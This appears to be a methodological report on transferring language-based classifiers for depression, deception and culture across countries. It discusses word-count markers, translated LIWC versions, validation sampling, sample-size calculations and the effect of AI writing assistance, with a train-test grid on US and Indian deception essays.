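Here k is the number of words, p is the share of people who use a given word, q is 1 − p, and σ² is the variance in how many of the words each person uses. For two words that half of people use, KR20 is 1 if the same people use both, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Some researchers ask for at least .60 on measures of this kind. But a high value doesn't show what the words measure. For example, when the researchers used a computer to group words that occur together, one group consisted of names of places around Qingdao.

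Most categories matched the regional facts, but "I" versus "we" did not. Grammar may be part of the reason, since Chinese writers can omit a subject that is clear from context. "We" can also mean a couple, a company or a whole country.

The test compared regional averages, so it doesn't show whether pronouns distinguish one Chinese writer from another. It may also have missed a weak link, because with only 31 provinces in mainland China, a correlation has to reach about .36 to be statistically significant. The rice theory is also contested. When other researchers reanalysed an earlier study that supported it and corrected what they considered errors, most of the findings disappeared. But pronoun use didn't correlate as expected with household structure or divorce either. Anyone who wants to use "I" and "we" to score Chinese writers' collectivism now needs evidence that the method works.

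### Signs of lying in six countries

Pronouns are also a popular sign of deception. English speakers tend to use fewer first-person pronouns when they lie, perhaps to distance themselves from the lie. *Deception Detection in Text and Its Relation to the Cultural Dimension* (Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which this pattern reversed. Paul Taylor and colleagues asked 320 people in North West England for true and false statements in English. White British and other White European participants used fewer first-person pronouns when lying, while Black African and South Asian participants used more. A lie detector trained on the White participants would therefore mistake a sign of lying in the others for a sign of honesty. The reversal appeared only in lies about experiences, not in lies about opinions.

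Papantoniou and colleagues looked for such differences in larger collections. They used ten sets of true and false texts from the United States, Belgium, India, Russia, Mexico and Romania, plus an eleventh that pools the five American sets. In each set, they compared about forty cues using the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the texts by a cue and checks whether the false ones tend to rank higher or lower than the true ones. They counted a difference only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 1 percent of the time.

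No cue distinguished true from false texts in every set, and none did in the Russian texts. Longer texts were more often true in most sets, but not in American book reviews or in stories from a radio quiz. In almost all sets, the past tense was more common in true texts and the present tense in false ones. Emotional words distinguished true from false texts by American and Belgian writers but not by Indian, Mexican or Romanian ones. References to places were more common in false texts in the Mexican and Romanian sets, but in true texts in the pooled American sets.

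Some of this may come from the type of text, since the sets include hotel reviews, class assignments and accounts of what someone did yesterday. The best comparison is between two sets from a single project, in which Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India wrote short English essays about abortion, the death penalty and a best friend. Each country supplied 300 true and 300 false essays. Fifteen cues distinguished true from false essays in the American set, compared with three in the Indian set. First-person pronouns were more common in the true American essays than in the false ones, but they did not distinguish true from false essays in the Indian set.

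With about forty cues and a 1 percent threshold, chance alone would produce fewer than one significant cue on average. So the Indian essays probably contain some cues to lying, but most cues on the list don't work there.

Papantoniou and colleagues consider two explanations, culture and fluency, which the data cannot separate. The first is that people in collectivistic cultures may hold back emotion to avoid conflict. The United States scores 91 and India 48 on a widely used index of individualism. The second is that the Indian writers were probably using a second language, and may write in much the same way whether or not they are lying. The essays were about equally easy to read (63.6 for the American set and 63.0 for the Indian set on a standard index), but the Americans wrote longer sentences with more subordinate clauses.

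Human judges have similar trouble. Papantoniou and colleagues list three studies in which people told truth from lies 54 to 59 percent of the time within their own culture but only 49 to 51 percent across cultures, no better than guessing.

### Depression on a peer-support site

Studies of depression have found many markers in online text, including self-focus, sadness and mentions of sleep problems. Loveys, Torrez and colleagues (2018) write in *Cross-cultural differences in language markers of depression online* that most of these studies used mainly White Western samples or did not report who the writers were. Their own study compared ethnic groups within the United States, using data from 7 Cups of Tea, an anonymous service on which people chat with trained volunteers.

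Loveys and colleagues analysed the messages of 1,593 users who had named depression as their main reason for joining. Of these, 1,093 were White, 280 Asian or Pacific Islander, 128 Hispanic or Latino, and 92 Black or African American. The average age was 21 and two-thirds were female. They excluded 15 Native American users because most of that group's text was not in English.

Asian users expressed less negative emotion than White and Black users and wrote less about health and death. White users mentioned death and self-harm more than the other groups. Black users rarely wrote about death but were fairly open about health, and Hispanic users expressed a lot of both positive and negative emotion. The groups also had much in common. "Friend", "work", "need", "year" and "can't" were among the leading words for all four when Loveys and colleagues extracted the main topics of each group's messages.

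They describe the analysis as exploratory and deliberately ran no significance tests on the word counts. A more basic limit is that everyone in the sample reported depression, so the comparison can't show whether Asian users write fewer negative words in general (a lower a) or whether their negative words increase less with depression (a smaller b). Telling the two apart requires messages from Asian users who aren't depressed. Either way, a classifier that relies on negative words would tend to give depressed Asian users scores that are too low.

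### Bodily and emotional symptoms

Clinicians have long reported that depressed patients in East Asia talk more about their bodies and Western patients more about their feelings. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence. In one study, 60 percent of Malaysian Chinese patients first presented with bodily symptoms, compared with 13 percent of white Australians. In another, Japanese college women reported more bodily distress than American ones. The usual explanation is stigma, since a person can seek help for exhaustion or pain without being seen as mentally ill.

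Some of the contrast may come from the psychiatrists. Sakai and colleagues cite a finding that Indian psychiatrists prioritize symptoms such as pain and poor sleep, while American psychiatrists prioritize symptoms such as pessimism about the future. A classifier trained on diagnoses from both countries would learn this difference along with any difference between the patients.

The way researchers ask about symptoms can affect which ones people report. Loveys and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Andrew Ryder and colleagues in which Chinese patients tended to name bodily symptoms when asked an open question. When interviewers asked about specific symptoms, the patients reported low mood and other psychological symptoms more often. This suggests that many of them had the same condition and described it in different words. An essay prompt is an open question, so a classifier's input would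 include only what the patients chose to mention.

Questionnaires can test whether the trait itself differs. *Factor analysis of depression symptoms across five broad cultural groups* examined which symptoms tend to occur together, using 18 screening questions answered online by 6,982 adults in Latin America, Southeast Asia, the former Soviet bloc, China and English-speaking Western countries. Depression seems to be similar but not identical across these groups. For example, questions about suicide formed their own cluster in most of the groups but not in all.

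*Cross-Cultural Differences in Mental Health Expressions on Social Media* (Rai, Shelat and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,200 Reddit users in India who posted in mental health forums with 1,200 users elsewhere, about 95 percent of them in Western countries. The study matched the two groups on estimated age and gender and added users who did not post in such forums. Words like "pain" and "sick" were less typical of the Indian group, the opposite of what we would expect if Indians generally expressed depression through the body. The Indian users wrote more about exams, family and work and more often asked for advice, while the Western users described symptoms and diagnoses. "I" and "me" were about three times as strongly associated with the Western group as with the Indian one.

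This doesn't refute the clinical studies, because the people differ. Indian Reddit users are mostly young and comfortable in English, and many have probably never seen a psychiatrist. They are also anonymous, so stigma gives them less reason to describe their distress as a bodily complaint. But the Reddit result does show that researchers can't assume a marker found in the clinic will also appear in online posts. Studies of social media can also disagree with each other. An earlier analysis of tweets, described by Loveys and colleagues, found that users with mental health problems from India and South Africa expressed less sadness than those from the US and Britain. On Reddit, however, sadness was more typical of the Indian group.

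### Why translated word lists differ

When the target population writes in another language, researchers often use a translation of LIWC. Kučera and Mehl (2022), in *Beyond English*, explain why the counts may not match. Finnish expresses "also in my cars" as a single word, *autoissanikin*, in which "my" is only a suffix. A program that counts whole words would find no first-person pronoun there. Meanings also differ. Some Austronesian languages use one word for both "pity" and "love", which would complicate a list of empathy words. Even within English, "old" is more closely related to age in Australia and to the past in the United States.

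Researchers have used TED talks, which are given in English and translated by volunteers, to measure how much the versions of LIWC2015 differ across languages. They ran transcripts of 1,753 talks in English, Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Romanian through the version for each language. Because the content was the same, equivalent word lists should have given about the same percentages in all 62 categories they compared.

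| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlations between pairs of versions | Above .50 in 312 of 372 comparisons |
| Average agreement among the four versions (intraclass correlation) | .63 overall, .69 for content categories, .54 for grammar and informal language |
| Categories with agreement below .50 | 11 of 62, including "he" and "she", adverbs and adjectives |
| Guessing the language from the percentages | Very accurate, except between English and Dutch |

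The versions mostly rank talks the same way on a category, but they give different percentages. The intraclass correlation used here is not affected by constant differences between versions, so it would be no lower if the Romanian list always gave two percentage points more than the English one. A researcher who compared raw percentages would mistake those two points for a difference between Romanians and Americans.

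The researchers tried standardising each text's score x within its language, z = (x − x̄)/s, where x̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the scores in that language. A program could then no longer guess the language better than chance. Standardised scores can be used to test whether people who write "I" more often are more depressed, but not whether one country is more depressed than another, because standardising sets every country's average to zero and removes any real difference too.

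"I" was among the categories that agreed best, but comparing "I" with "we" failed as a measure of culture in China. A good translation makes word counts comparable, but researchers still have to find out what the words mean to the people who use them. Translated talks also miss some of the differences between cultures, since Romanians writing their own essays may choose other topics and phrases.

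### Asking people what they would write

A researcher starts with the classifier's strongest markers, which in a word-count model are the categories with the largest weights. For a fine-tuned language model, the researcher can find them by deleting or replacing words in a few dozen essays and noting which changes move the score most.

Local experts then judge the markers. Rai and colleagues showed two clinical psychologists who practise in India the topics, or groups of words, that were typical of the Indian users. The psychologists independently rated how common each topic was among their patients, from 0 to 5, and agreed 81 percent of the time. Both rated 80 percent of the twenty most typical topics as common, and at least one rated 56 percent of all 109 topics as common. They did not recognise topics such as video games and programming, which Rai and colleagues think may point to isolated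 young people who never reach a clinic. An expert may therefore reject a topic because it has nothing to do with depression, or because the expert doesn't meet the people who write about it.

This step would be more useful if the researcher mixed in topics typical of the Western users, without saying which are which, to check that the experts don't just agree with everything. The researcher could also ask whether a topic becomes more frequent as people get more depressed, since a topic that is common among patients may be common among everyone.

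Experts know the condition but may not write like the target population, so the next step is to interview ten or fifteen of its members. They read the essay prompt and say what they would write, what a friend who was doing badly would write, and what nobody would put in writing for a stranger. Asking first in the language they use at home can bring up expressions that have no English equivalent. Asking specific questions after the open ones, as Ryder and colleagues did, helps separate what people don't feel from what they don't mention. A chatbot is a poor substitute for these interviews. Sakai and colleagues asked GPT-4o and four small open models to choose symptoms for people from six countries, and with English prompts they reproduced the clinical pattern in only 3 of 30 settings. Newer models may do better.

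The results go into a table of markers with the expected direction in each group. Here is the start of one for depression, with the mostly Western Reddit users standing in for Americans:

| Marker | Americans, as depression increases | Indians, as depression increases | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | More (flat among Black Americans) | Slightly more | Reddit posts |
| Sadness words | More | More | Reddit posts, though tweets point the other way |
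| Pain and illness | More | Unknown | Clinical studies suggest more, Reddit posts less |
| Exams and college | No change | More | Reddit posts |
| Requests for advice | No change | More | Reddit posts |
| Alcohol and drugs | More | No change or less | Reddit posts |

These entries are guesses, partly because Rai and colleagues measured which words are typical of a group, not how word use changes with severity. "From India," for example, was typical of the Indian users but isn't a symptom. In *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Use of Online Mental Health Support Forums*, users from three Asian countries also mentioned their own country more often than a mostly Western group of users did. A classifier trained on such posts could learn to treat the name of a country as a sign of depression.

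The researcher has to complete the table before seeing any new essays, because it is easy to find a cultural explanation for any result afterwards. If each of 20 markers can go up or down, guessing would get about 10 directions right on average, and 15 or more only about 2 percent of the time. This calculation assumes the markers are independent, so 15 correct directions are weaker evidence if some markers tend to occur together.

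### The risk of stereotypes

One objection to comparing countries this way is that it replaces one bias with another. A table with a column for "Indians" treats more than a billion people as if they wrote alike. Papantoniou and colleagues acknowledge that a single score for a whole country may be an oversimplification, and Sakai and colleagues make a similar point about their six countries. The Weibo study's main finding, that people in different parts of one country write differently, supports the objection. The labels could also do harm. If a counselling service expected Indian students to describe depression through headaches, it could miss a student who writes plainly that she feels hopeless.

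Each entry is a hypothesis about how a marker relates to a trait, and researchers can test it on people whose depression they have measured. If "exam" isn't associated with higher depression scores among Indian students, they delete the entry. Even a hypothesis that almost everyone found plausible can fail this test, as the one about pronouns did in China.

The reply holds only if researchers run the test on individuals and don't just compare national averages. It also helps to record the language people speak at home, their schooling, and how long they have lived abroad. If Indian students who grew up speaking English use "I" the same way American students do, the results should be grouped by first language rather than by country.

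## Collecting a validation sample in the new population

The university in Chennai now has a table of predictions but no essays to test them on. It needs a validation sample, meaning people from the target population who each write a text and supply a criterion score, such as their score on a depression questionnaire. The text and the score should be collected within about a week of each other. Depression changes over a few months, so a questionnaire from the start of term is a poor check on an essay from the end of it.

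### Whom to recruit

Most researchers look first to the online marketplaces that supplied the American essays, but these have few workers in many other countries. For *Cross-cultural Deception Detection*, Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea (2014) got too few contributions from Mexico on Mechanical Turk, so they recruited through their own contacts, which took much longer and produced fewer essays. Prolific has a similar problem. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, a writing experiment with Indians and Americans, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited in India until the number of participants levelled off, then looked for about as many Americans. They got 60 Indians. A follow-up by Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, had 73. By contrast, Sehgal, Tonneau and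 colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, report 101,954 active Prolific workers in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada.

The university has a better option, because it has a list of its students and can invite a random sample of them. Many other organisations that want to use a classifier can do the same, such as a clinic with its patients. The sample can still be biased if, for example, badly depressed students ignore the invitation, so it helps to send reminders and to compare late responders with early ones. Researchers without a list can recruit through local colleges, clinics or employers, preferably more than one, since each reaches different people.

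Some common eligibility rules suit an experiment that needs a clear contrast between two cultures, but not a validation sample. Agarwal and colleagues kept only people who had spent their whole lives in one country, and Gao and colleagues excluded anyone who had lived abroad for more than six months. The university will also score students who went to school in Dubai or Singapore, so its sample should include them and record where they grew up. Nationality and language are only proxies for culture, a limitation that Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in their own work, *Culturally-Aware Conversations*.

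### What matching hides

Matching the new sample to the American one on age, gender and education makes the two easier to compare. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the Indian and American groups were close in average age (33 and 36) and in the share with a degree (85 and 90 percent), but 72 percent of the Indians were men, compared with 48 percent of the Americans. The researchers worried that the Indians might know American culture better than most of their compatriots do, so they gave everyone a short survey of values. The groups differed on eight of its ten values, so they weren't culturally the same, but the Indian participants may still be quite unlike other Indians.

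Matching can hide a large error. Suppose a classifier is right on average for Indian graduates but scores Indians without a degree one point too low. The average error is only 0.1 points in a matched sample with 90 percent graduates, but 0.8 points in a population with 20 percent graduates.

The solution is to recruit by quota, for example 200 graduates and 200 people without a degree. The researcher can then compare Indian graduates with American graduates, which is the matched comparison, and also estimate the error for the whole target population as

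ē = Σ W_g · e_g

where W_g is the share of group g in the target population and e_g is the average error for that group in the sample. Quotas cost more because each group has to be large enough to give a useful estimate. They also work only for characteristics that someone thought to record. If the classifier goes wrong mainly for students who went to a Tamil-medium school, a sample with perfect quotas for age, gender and education won't show it.

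### Which language people write in

People in the sample should write in the language of the texts that the classifier will score. If students send the counselling service messages in English, the essays should be in English, even from students who would rather write in Tamil. The researcher should also ask how fluent participants are in that language. Of the 60 Indians in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 59 said they spoke English, but the group listed 18 languages, and someone who speaks English at work may be less fluent when writing about sadness in it.

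If researchers plan to translate Tamil messages and feed them to the English classifier, they should run the validation essays through the same translation program, because its mistakes become part of the measure. *Grounding the Comparative Turn in Communications*, a framework for comparing texts across languages, recommends back-translation as a check, which means translating the texts into English and back, perhaps several times, to see whether the meaning stays stable.

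Back-translation catches garbled sentences, but it can miss changes to the markers the classifier counts. Tamil verb endings show who is acting, so a writer can leave out the word for "I". An English translation has to add it, and the classifier then counts an "I" that the student never wrote. Translating back into Tamil can remove the word again, in which case comparing the two Tamil texts won't reveal the problem.

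Bilingual students allow a more direct test. Each writes one essay in Tamil and one in English, on similar topics and in random order. Since the same people write both sets, a gap between the average scores must come from the language, the translation or the classifier.

### Translating the questionnaire

The criterion questionnaire may need translating even if the essays don't, since a student can write a decent essay in English and still misread a question about feelings. Usually, two people each translate the questionnaire and then agree on one version. A third person, who has not seen the original, translates that version back into English. The team compares the result with the original and revises the items whose meaning has changed.

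Back-translation can miss errors here too. For example, one of Batson's adjectives for empathy is "moved". A translator might pick a word that only means "shifted from one place to another", and the back-translation would still read "moved". To find such mistakes, the researcher can have about ten students explain each item in their own words.

A poor translation can also make a good classifier look bad. If r_true is the correlation that the classifier would have with an error-free criterion, then the correlation the researcher observes is about

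r_observed = r_true · √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in questionnaire scores that isn't random error. Suppose the classifier reaches .39 in the United States with a questionnaire whose reliability is .87. With a translation whose reliability is only .60, the same classifier would reach about .32 in Chennai, even if it worked equally well there. The researcher could mistake this for transfer loss, which is the fall in accuracy when a classifier moves to new people. So it is worth computing the questionnaire's reliability separately in each group before blaming the classifier.

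The translated questionnaire also needs local norms, which are records of how people in the target population usually score. On the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, clinicians often treat 10 or more as a sign of probable depression. If students in Chennai avoid high ratings, that threshold will miss some who are depressed. Local norms can show that a student scores higher than 90 percent of her fellow students, but not how many students are depressed. A cutoff at the 90th percentile selects the top 10 percent regardless of how many are depressed, so if 30 percent are depressed during exams, it misses at least two-thirds of them.

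### Ratings by clinicians and native speakers

Setting a cutoff requires a judgement from outside the questionnaire, usually a clinical interview. Interviews are expensive, so the researcher can interview everyone with a high questionnaire score and a random subset of the rest, then weight the results to represent the whole sample. The clinicians shouldn't see the essay or the classifier's score, because either could influence their diagnoses. Indian and American psychiatrists prioritise different symptoms of depression, so it is better for clinicians to record each symptom separately than to give only a diagnosis.

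When a construct is a property of the text, such as how empathetic a message sounds, native speakers who share the writers' background can rate it. The main difficulty is getting raters in different countries to apply the same definition. *Grounding the Comparative Turn in Communications* recommends training all raters together, using one definition with local examples. At least two raters should score the original texts in each language. Raters from different countries should also score some of the same texts, translated into a shared language. If the Tamil raters agree with one another and the American raters do too, but the two groups disagree about the same texts, they are probably using different standards.

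The percentage of texts on which raters agree is misleading for anything rare. Suppose two raters each mark 5 of 100 messages as mentioning self-harm, but they never mark the same message. They agree on 90 percent of the messages, yet Krippendorff's alpha is about −.05, slightly worse than chance.

Few studies have enough raters to show what is normal in a country. Havaldar and colleagues asked people from eight countries which of five replies best suited a conversation, and took the middle half of each country's answers as the accepted range, assuming the answers were normally distributed. They had three raters per country because they could not find more on Prolific, although they had chosen countries where it has many users. With three answers, the 95 percent interval for the true spread runs from about half to six times the estimated spread.

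### How many people

The number depends on how small a loss of accuracy the researcher wants to be able to detect. Correlations are awkward to compare directly because their random error depends on their size. Fisher's z transformation solves this:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of people, whatever the size of the correlation. The standard error of the difference in z between two groups of n people each is about √(2/(n − 3)).

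Suppose the researcher uses the usual 5 percent significance level, which requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard deviations. To exceed that 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, so 2.80 in all. Setting z₁ − z₂ = 2.80·√(2/(n − 3)) and solving for n gives

n = 3 + 2 · [2.80 / (z₁ − z₂)]²

Suppose the classifier correlates with the questionnaire at .39 among Americans and .13 in the new population. The z values are .412 and .131, a difference of .281, so the study needs 202 people per group. If the correlation in the new population is .30 instead, the difference in z is only .102, and the study needs about 1,500 people per group. The last column of the table shows how often a study with 60 people per group, the size of Agarwal and colleagues' Indian group, would detect each loss.

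| r among Americans | r in the new population | People needed per group | Chance of detecting the loss with 60 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| .39 | .13 | 202 | 32% |
| .39 | .20 | 363 | 20% |
| .39 | .25 | 645 | 13% |
| .39 | .30 | 1,504 | 8% |

A study with 60 people per group will usually miss even a fall in the correlation from .39 to .13, so finding no significant difference is very weak evidence that the classifier works equally well in both populations. Reporting the 95% confidence interval around the new correlation is more honest. With 60 people and an r of .39, the interval runs from .15 to .59.

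An existing American sample reduces the number of new people needed. If it has 1,000 people, 114 new ones are enough to tell a correlation of .13 from one of .39. Even with an unlimited number of Americans, the new sample would need about 103 people. These figures count people, so 20 students who each write ten essays are a sample of 20.

A yes-or-no classifier needs its own calculation, because what matters is how many of the depressed people it finds. Suppose a study includes 15 depressed Nigerians and the classifier detects 2 of them. The detection rate is 13 percent, but its 95 percent interval is

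[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 2/15, n is 15, and z is now fixed at 1.96. The interval runs from about 4 to 38 percent, so the classifier may miss nearly every depressed student or find more than a third of them, and 15 people are too few to determine which. To estimate the rate to within about 10 percentage points, the researcher needs roughly 96 depressed people. If 20 percent of students are depressed, that means recruiting about 480 students.

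### Writing with and without AI

Most of the essays used to train today's classifiers were written before ChatGPT. Many people now use language models to finish their sentences or polish their writing, so researchers have to decide whether participants in the validation sample may do the same.

Crowdworkers seem to use AI rarely in their submissions. Sehgal and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and matched them to 712,930 submissions on Prolific. ChatGPT had helped with 1 percent of the submissions, although 68 percent of the workers had used it for at least one. The rate may be higher for essays, because AI help was more common in longer tasks. The study also did not count other chatbots, which three-quarters of these workers used, and it covered only the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada.

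Forbidding AI does little to deter those who use it. In studies whose instructions prohibited AI, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions with a recorded payment decision, and the workers were paid for all 60. Five percent of the workers made 64 percent of the AI-assisted submissions, so accepting only one essay per person limits the damage a heavy user can do.

A sample from Prolific may thus be mostly written without AI help, while the messages a classifier will score are not. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested this mismatch in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They trained several kinds of classifier to predict people's recorded traits from four collections of texts: speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, essays by 2,348 American students, Facebook posts by 2,691 people who had answered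 a questionnaire on moral values, and the news essays of 57 workers from *Empathic Conversations*. They then had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite the texts, with instructions such as "Rephrase the following text", and ran the classifiers on the new versions.

The measure of accuracy was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 reflects both wrong labels and missed cases, and averaging it over all classes means a classifier can't score well by always choosing the most common one.

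| Trait | F1 on original texts | F1 on rewritten texts | F1 by chance | Share of the margin over chance that was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | .351 | .260 | .244 | 85% |
| Empathy | .657 | .603 | .541 | 47% |
| Personality | .658 | .602 | .514 | 39% |
| Gender | .694 | .623 | .495 | 36% |
| Moral values | .640 | .578 | .521 | 52% |
| Party | .664 | .591 | .490 | 42% |

Across all comparisons, the classifiers lost about 6 points of F1, which Sourati and colleagues describe as a small to moderate effect. They stress that accuracy stayed above chance, but it was not far above chance to begin with, and for most traits the classifiers lost between a third and a half of that margin. The empathy classifier fell from 12 points above chance to 6.

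After rewriting, the classifiers more often misclassified authors as older, male, Democratic, less empathic, less extraverted and more concerned with morality. The shifts were largest for party and age and fairly small for gender and empathy. The age, gender and party results came from speeches in Congress, with records going back to the 1870s, so they may not apply to a student's polished email. The empathy result is based on 57 American crowdworkers.

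Sourati and colleagues also checked which word-based markers survived. The correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words did (r = .190 before and .199 after), but the difference between men and women in how often they used such words shrank to about a third of its size and was no longer significant. Some of the losses they report are less convincing. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronouns became non-significant after falling only from .064 to .055.

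The rewriting kept the meaning. In 87 percent of cases, the similarity between the embeddings of the old and new texts was above .95. A text can therefore keep its meaning while losing much of what a classifier uses, which is another reason not to rely on back-translation alone. The main limitation is that the models, which are now old, rewrote whole texts by themselves, whereas people accept some of a model's suggestions and reject others.

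Agarwal and colleagues asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write at least 50 words each about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half of them got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing Tab. The suggestions made up 53 percent of the text in the Indians' final essays and 42 percent in the Americans'.

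When participants wrote with AI suggestions, the average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from .48 to .54. Most of the change was in the Indian essays. With AI, they moved further toward unassisted American essays than American essays moved toward unassisted Indian ones. One participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another, writing with AI, mentioned "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since the suggestions reduced errors about equally in both groups.

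A classifier trained to tell the two countries' essays apart was right 91 percent of the time when people wrote without AI suggestions and 84 percent when they wrote with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 percent, but there were only 53 emails written without suggestions and 65 with them, so the size of the fall is uncertain. A fall is plausible, though, and Gao and colleagues again found that Indians relied on suggestions more than Americans did. They also found that people relied on suggestions about 20 percent less after seeing an overview of the values attributed to the AI, so what researchers tell writers about a tool can also change the essays.

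An AI-assisted validation sample can therefore hide a bias. If AI suggestions make Indian and American essays more alike, a classifier may give both groups similar scores, and the researcher may conclude that it is fair, even though it could still misjudge students who write without help. Conversely, if participants write without AI, the classifier can look more accurate than it will be on messages polished with AI.

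Participants should therefore write the way the target population writes now. If the university plans to collect essays in an exam hall without internet access, it should collect the validation essays in the same setting. If it plans to score messages that students type at home, it should first ask a few dozen of them how they usually write, including whether they use a phone or a laptop, autocomplete, a chatbot, or a program that translates from Tamil. Participants can then use the same tools and report afterwards which ones they used, with a promise that the answer won't affect their pay. If habits are mixed, the university can randomly assign students to write with or without AI and measure accuracy in both conditions. Each condition needs the full number of students, so telling .13 from .39 takes 202 in each. The university will also have to repeat the validation when its students' tools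 change.

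## Comparing accuracy across countries and demographic groups

Once the university in Chennai has a validation sample, it can run the American classifier on its students' essays and correlate the scores with the questionnaire. Suppose r is .13, compared with .39 among Americans. The university can't tell from these correlations why the classifier does worse in Chennai. The classifier may rely on American habits of writing, in which case training it on essays from Chennai should help. Or the students' essays may contain too little information about depression for any classifier, in which case retraining would waste money.

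### The train-test grid

To tell these two cases apart, researchers train one model on each group and test every model on every group. The results form a grid with a row for each training group and a column for each test group. Write A(US, IN) for the accuracy of a model trained on American essays and tested on Indian ones. The cells on the diagonal, such as A(IN, IN), show how well a model does on new essays from its own group. The fall in accuracy when the American model moves to India has two parts:

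A(US, US) − A(US, IN) = [A(US, US) − A(IN, IN)] + [A(IN, IN) − A(US, IN)]

The left-hand bracket marks the difficulty gap, which is how much harder Indian essays are to score, even for a model trained on Indian essays. The right-hand bracket marks the training gap, which is the accuracy lost by training on American essays instead. Training on Indian essays can close the training gap but not the difficulty gap.

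Comparing accuracy across countries is only fair if each model has the same amount of training data. Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea trained a model to detect lies using American essays machine-translated into Spanish, and it classified 62 percent of the Mexican essays correctly. A model trained on Mexican essays classified 58 percent correctly. There were 600 American essays and only 350 Mexican ones, so this result doesn't show that American essays are better than Mexican ones for learning how Mexicans lie.

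### True and false essays from the United States and India

The American and Indian parts of that study are the most relevant here. They are the crowdsourced English essays that Papantoniou and colleagues searched for signs of lying. Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea trained a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. Its inputs were counts of either single words or LIWC categories. They trained and tested it separately for each topic, using ten-fold cross-validation within each country. Half the essays were false, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

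Some of the averages printed in the paper don't match the figures for the three topics. For example, the paper gives 69.05 percent for the United States with all LIWC categories, but the three topics average 68.05 percent. The table therefore shows recalculated averages.

| Input | US to US | India to India | US to India | India to US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All LIWC categories | 68.1% | 63.6% | 55.1% | 52.5% |
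| Linguistic categories only | 69.6% | 60.1% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| Psychological categories only | 64.0% | 56.7% | 49.6% | 47.0% |
| Single words | 65.5% | 54.7% | 56.0% | 53.1% |

With all categories, the American model's accuracy is about 13 points lower on Indian essays than on American ones. The difficulty gap accounts for about 4.4 of those points and the training gap for 8.5. With only the linguistic categories, which cover grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and negations, the training gap shrinks to 0.4 points. Each country's figure comes from 600 essays and has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true training gap with the linguistic categories could still be 5 points, but the improvement is clear.

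Grammatical words may transfer better between countries because people use them whatever the topic, so the model has fewer local habits to learn. The other categories depend more on what people write about and how they talk about feelings. The psychological categories alone work moderately well for Americans (64 percent) but fall to chance in India. A model with access to all categories picks up some of these local markers, which make it more accurate in the country where it was trained and less accurate elsewhere.

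The linguistic model still isn't a good one for Indian essays. It is 10 points less accurate on them than on American essays, and almost all of this is a difficulty gap. The transfer also works in only one direction, since a model trained on Indian essays gets 60.8 percent on American ones, 9 points below the American model. Of the four combinations of training and test country, three give the linguistic model close to 60 percent accuracy, and only the American model on American essays does better. One explanation is that the two sets of essays share a few signs of lying, enough for about 60 percent accuracy, and the American essays contain some extra ones. This would fit the results of Papantoniou and colleagues, who found that far more of their cues worked in the American set than in the Indian one.

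Some of the signs of lying shared across countries may come from the task. Everyone wrote the true essay first and the false one second, and in all three countries the false essays were shorter on average (62 words against 81). People may write less when they lie, or they may have been tired of the topic. If Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea did not divide their category counts by essay length, longer essays would get higher counts of pronouns and articles. The model could then identify the second essay in any country without learning anything about lying. A grid can't detect this, because both groups followed the same instructions in the same order. Researchers can avoid the problem by randomising the order.

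On the American death penalty essays, the Indian model with all LIWC categories was right only 39 percent of the time. Guessing would rarely do that badly on around 200 essays. An accuracy this far below 50 percent suggests that some markers point the opposite way in the other country, as with the first-person pronouns of liars in North West England.

Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea nevertheless report that several word classes distinguish truth from lies in every country. For example, writers refer to themselves more often in true essays. But the reported scores for the American and Indian essays are identical to the second decimal place for four classes ("I", "we", friends and optimism), which probably reflects a copying error. Papantoniou and colleagues also found no link between first-person pronouns and honesty in the Indian essays.

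### Newer lie detectors

The 2014 study used a method that was simple even then. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) tried newer models on the same 1,200 English essays, pooling the two countries. They trained on some topics and tested on others, so a model couldn't benefit from knowing how people argue about a particular topic, such as abortion. Classifiers that used about sixty linguistic features got between 57 and 66 percent right, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa model got 62 percent. Four large language models that received only instructions got 49 to 51 percent. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, labeled nearly every essay honest and identified only about 1 percent of the deceptive ones.

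A decade of progress in language models therefore did little to improve accuracy on these essays. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that earlier successes came from quirks in how researchers collected the texts. To test this, they asked people in Germany and the United Kingdom to argue for a claim they believed and for one they didn't, with half writing the false argument first. None of the usual cues correlated significantly with lying in either language, and most models stayed close to chance. Word count, which correlated with honesty at .22 in the American and Indian essays, had a negligible correlation in the new ones.

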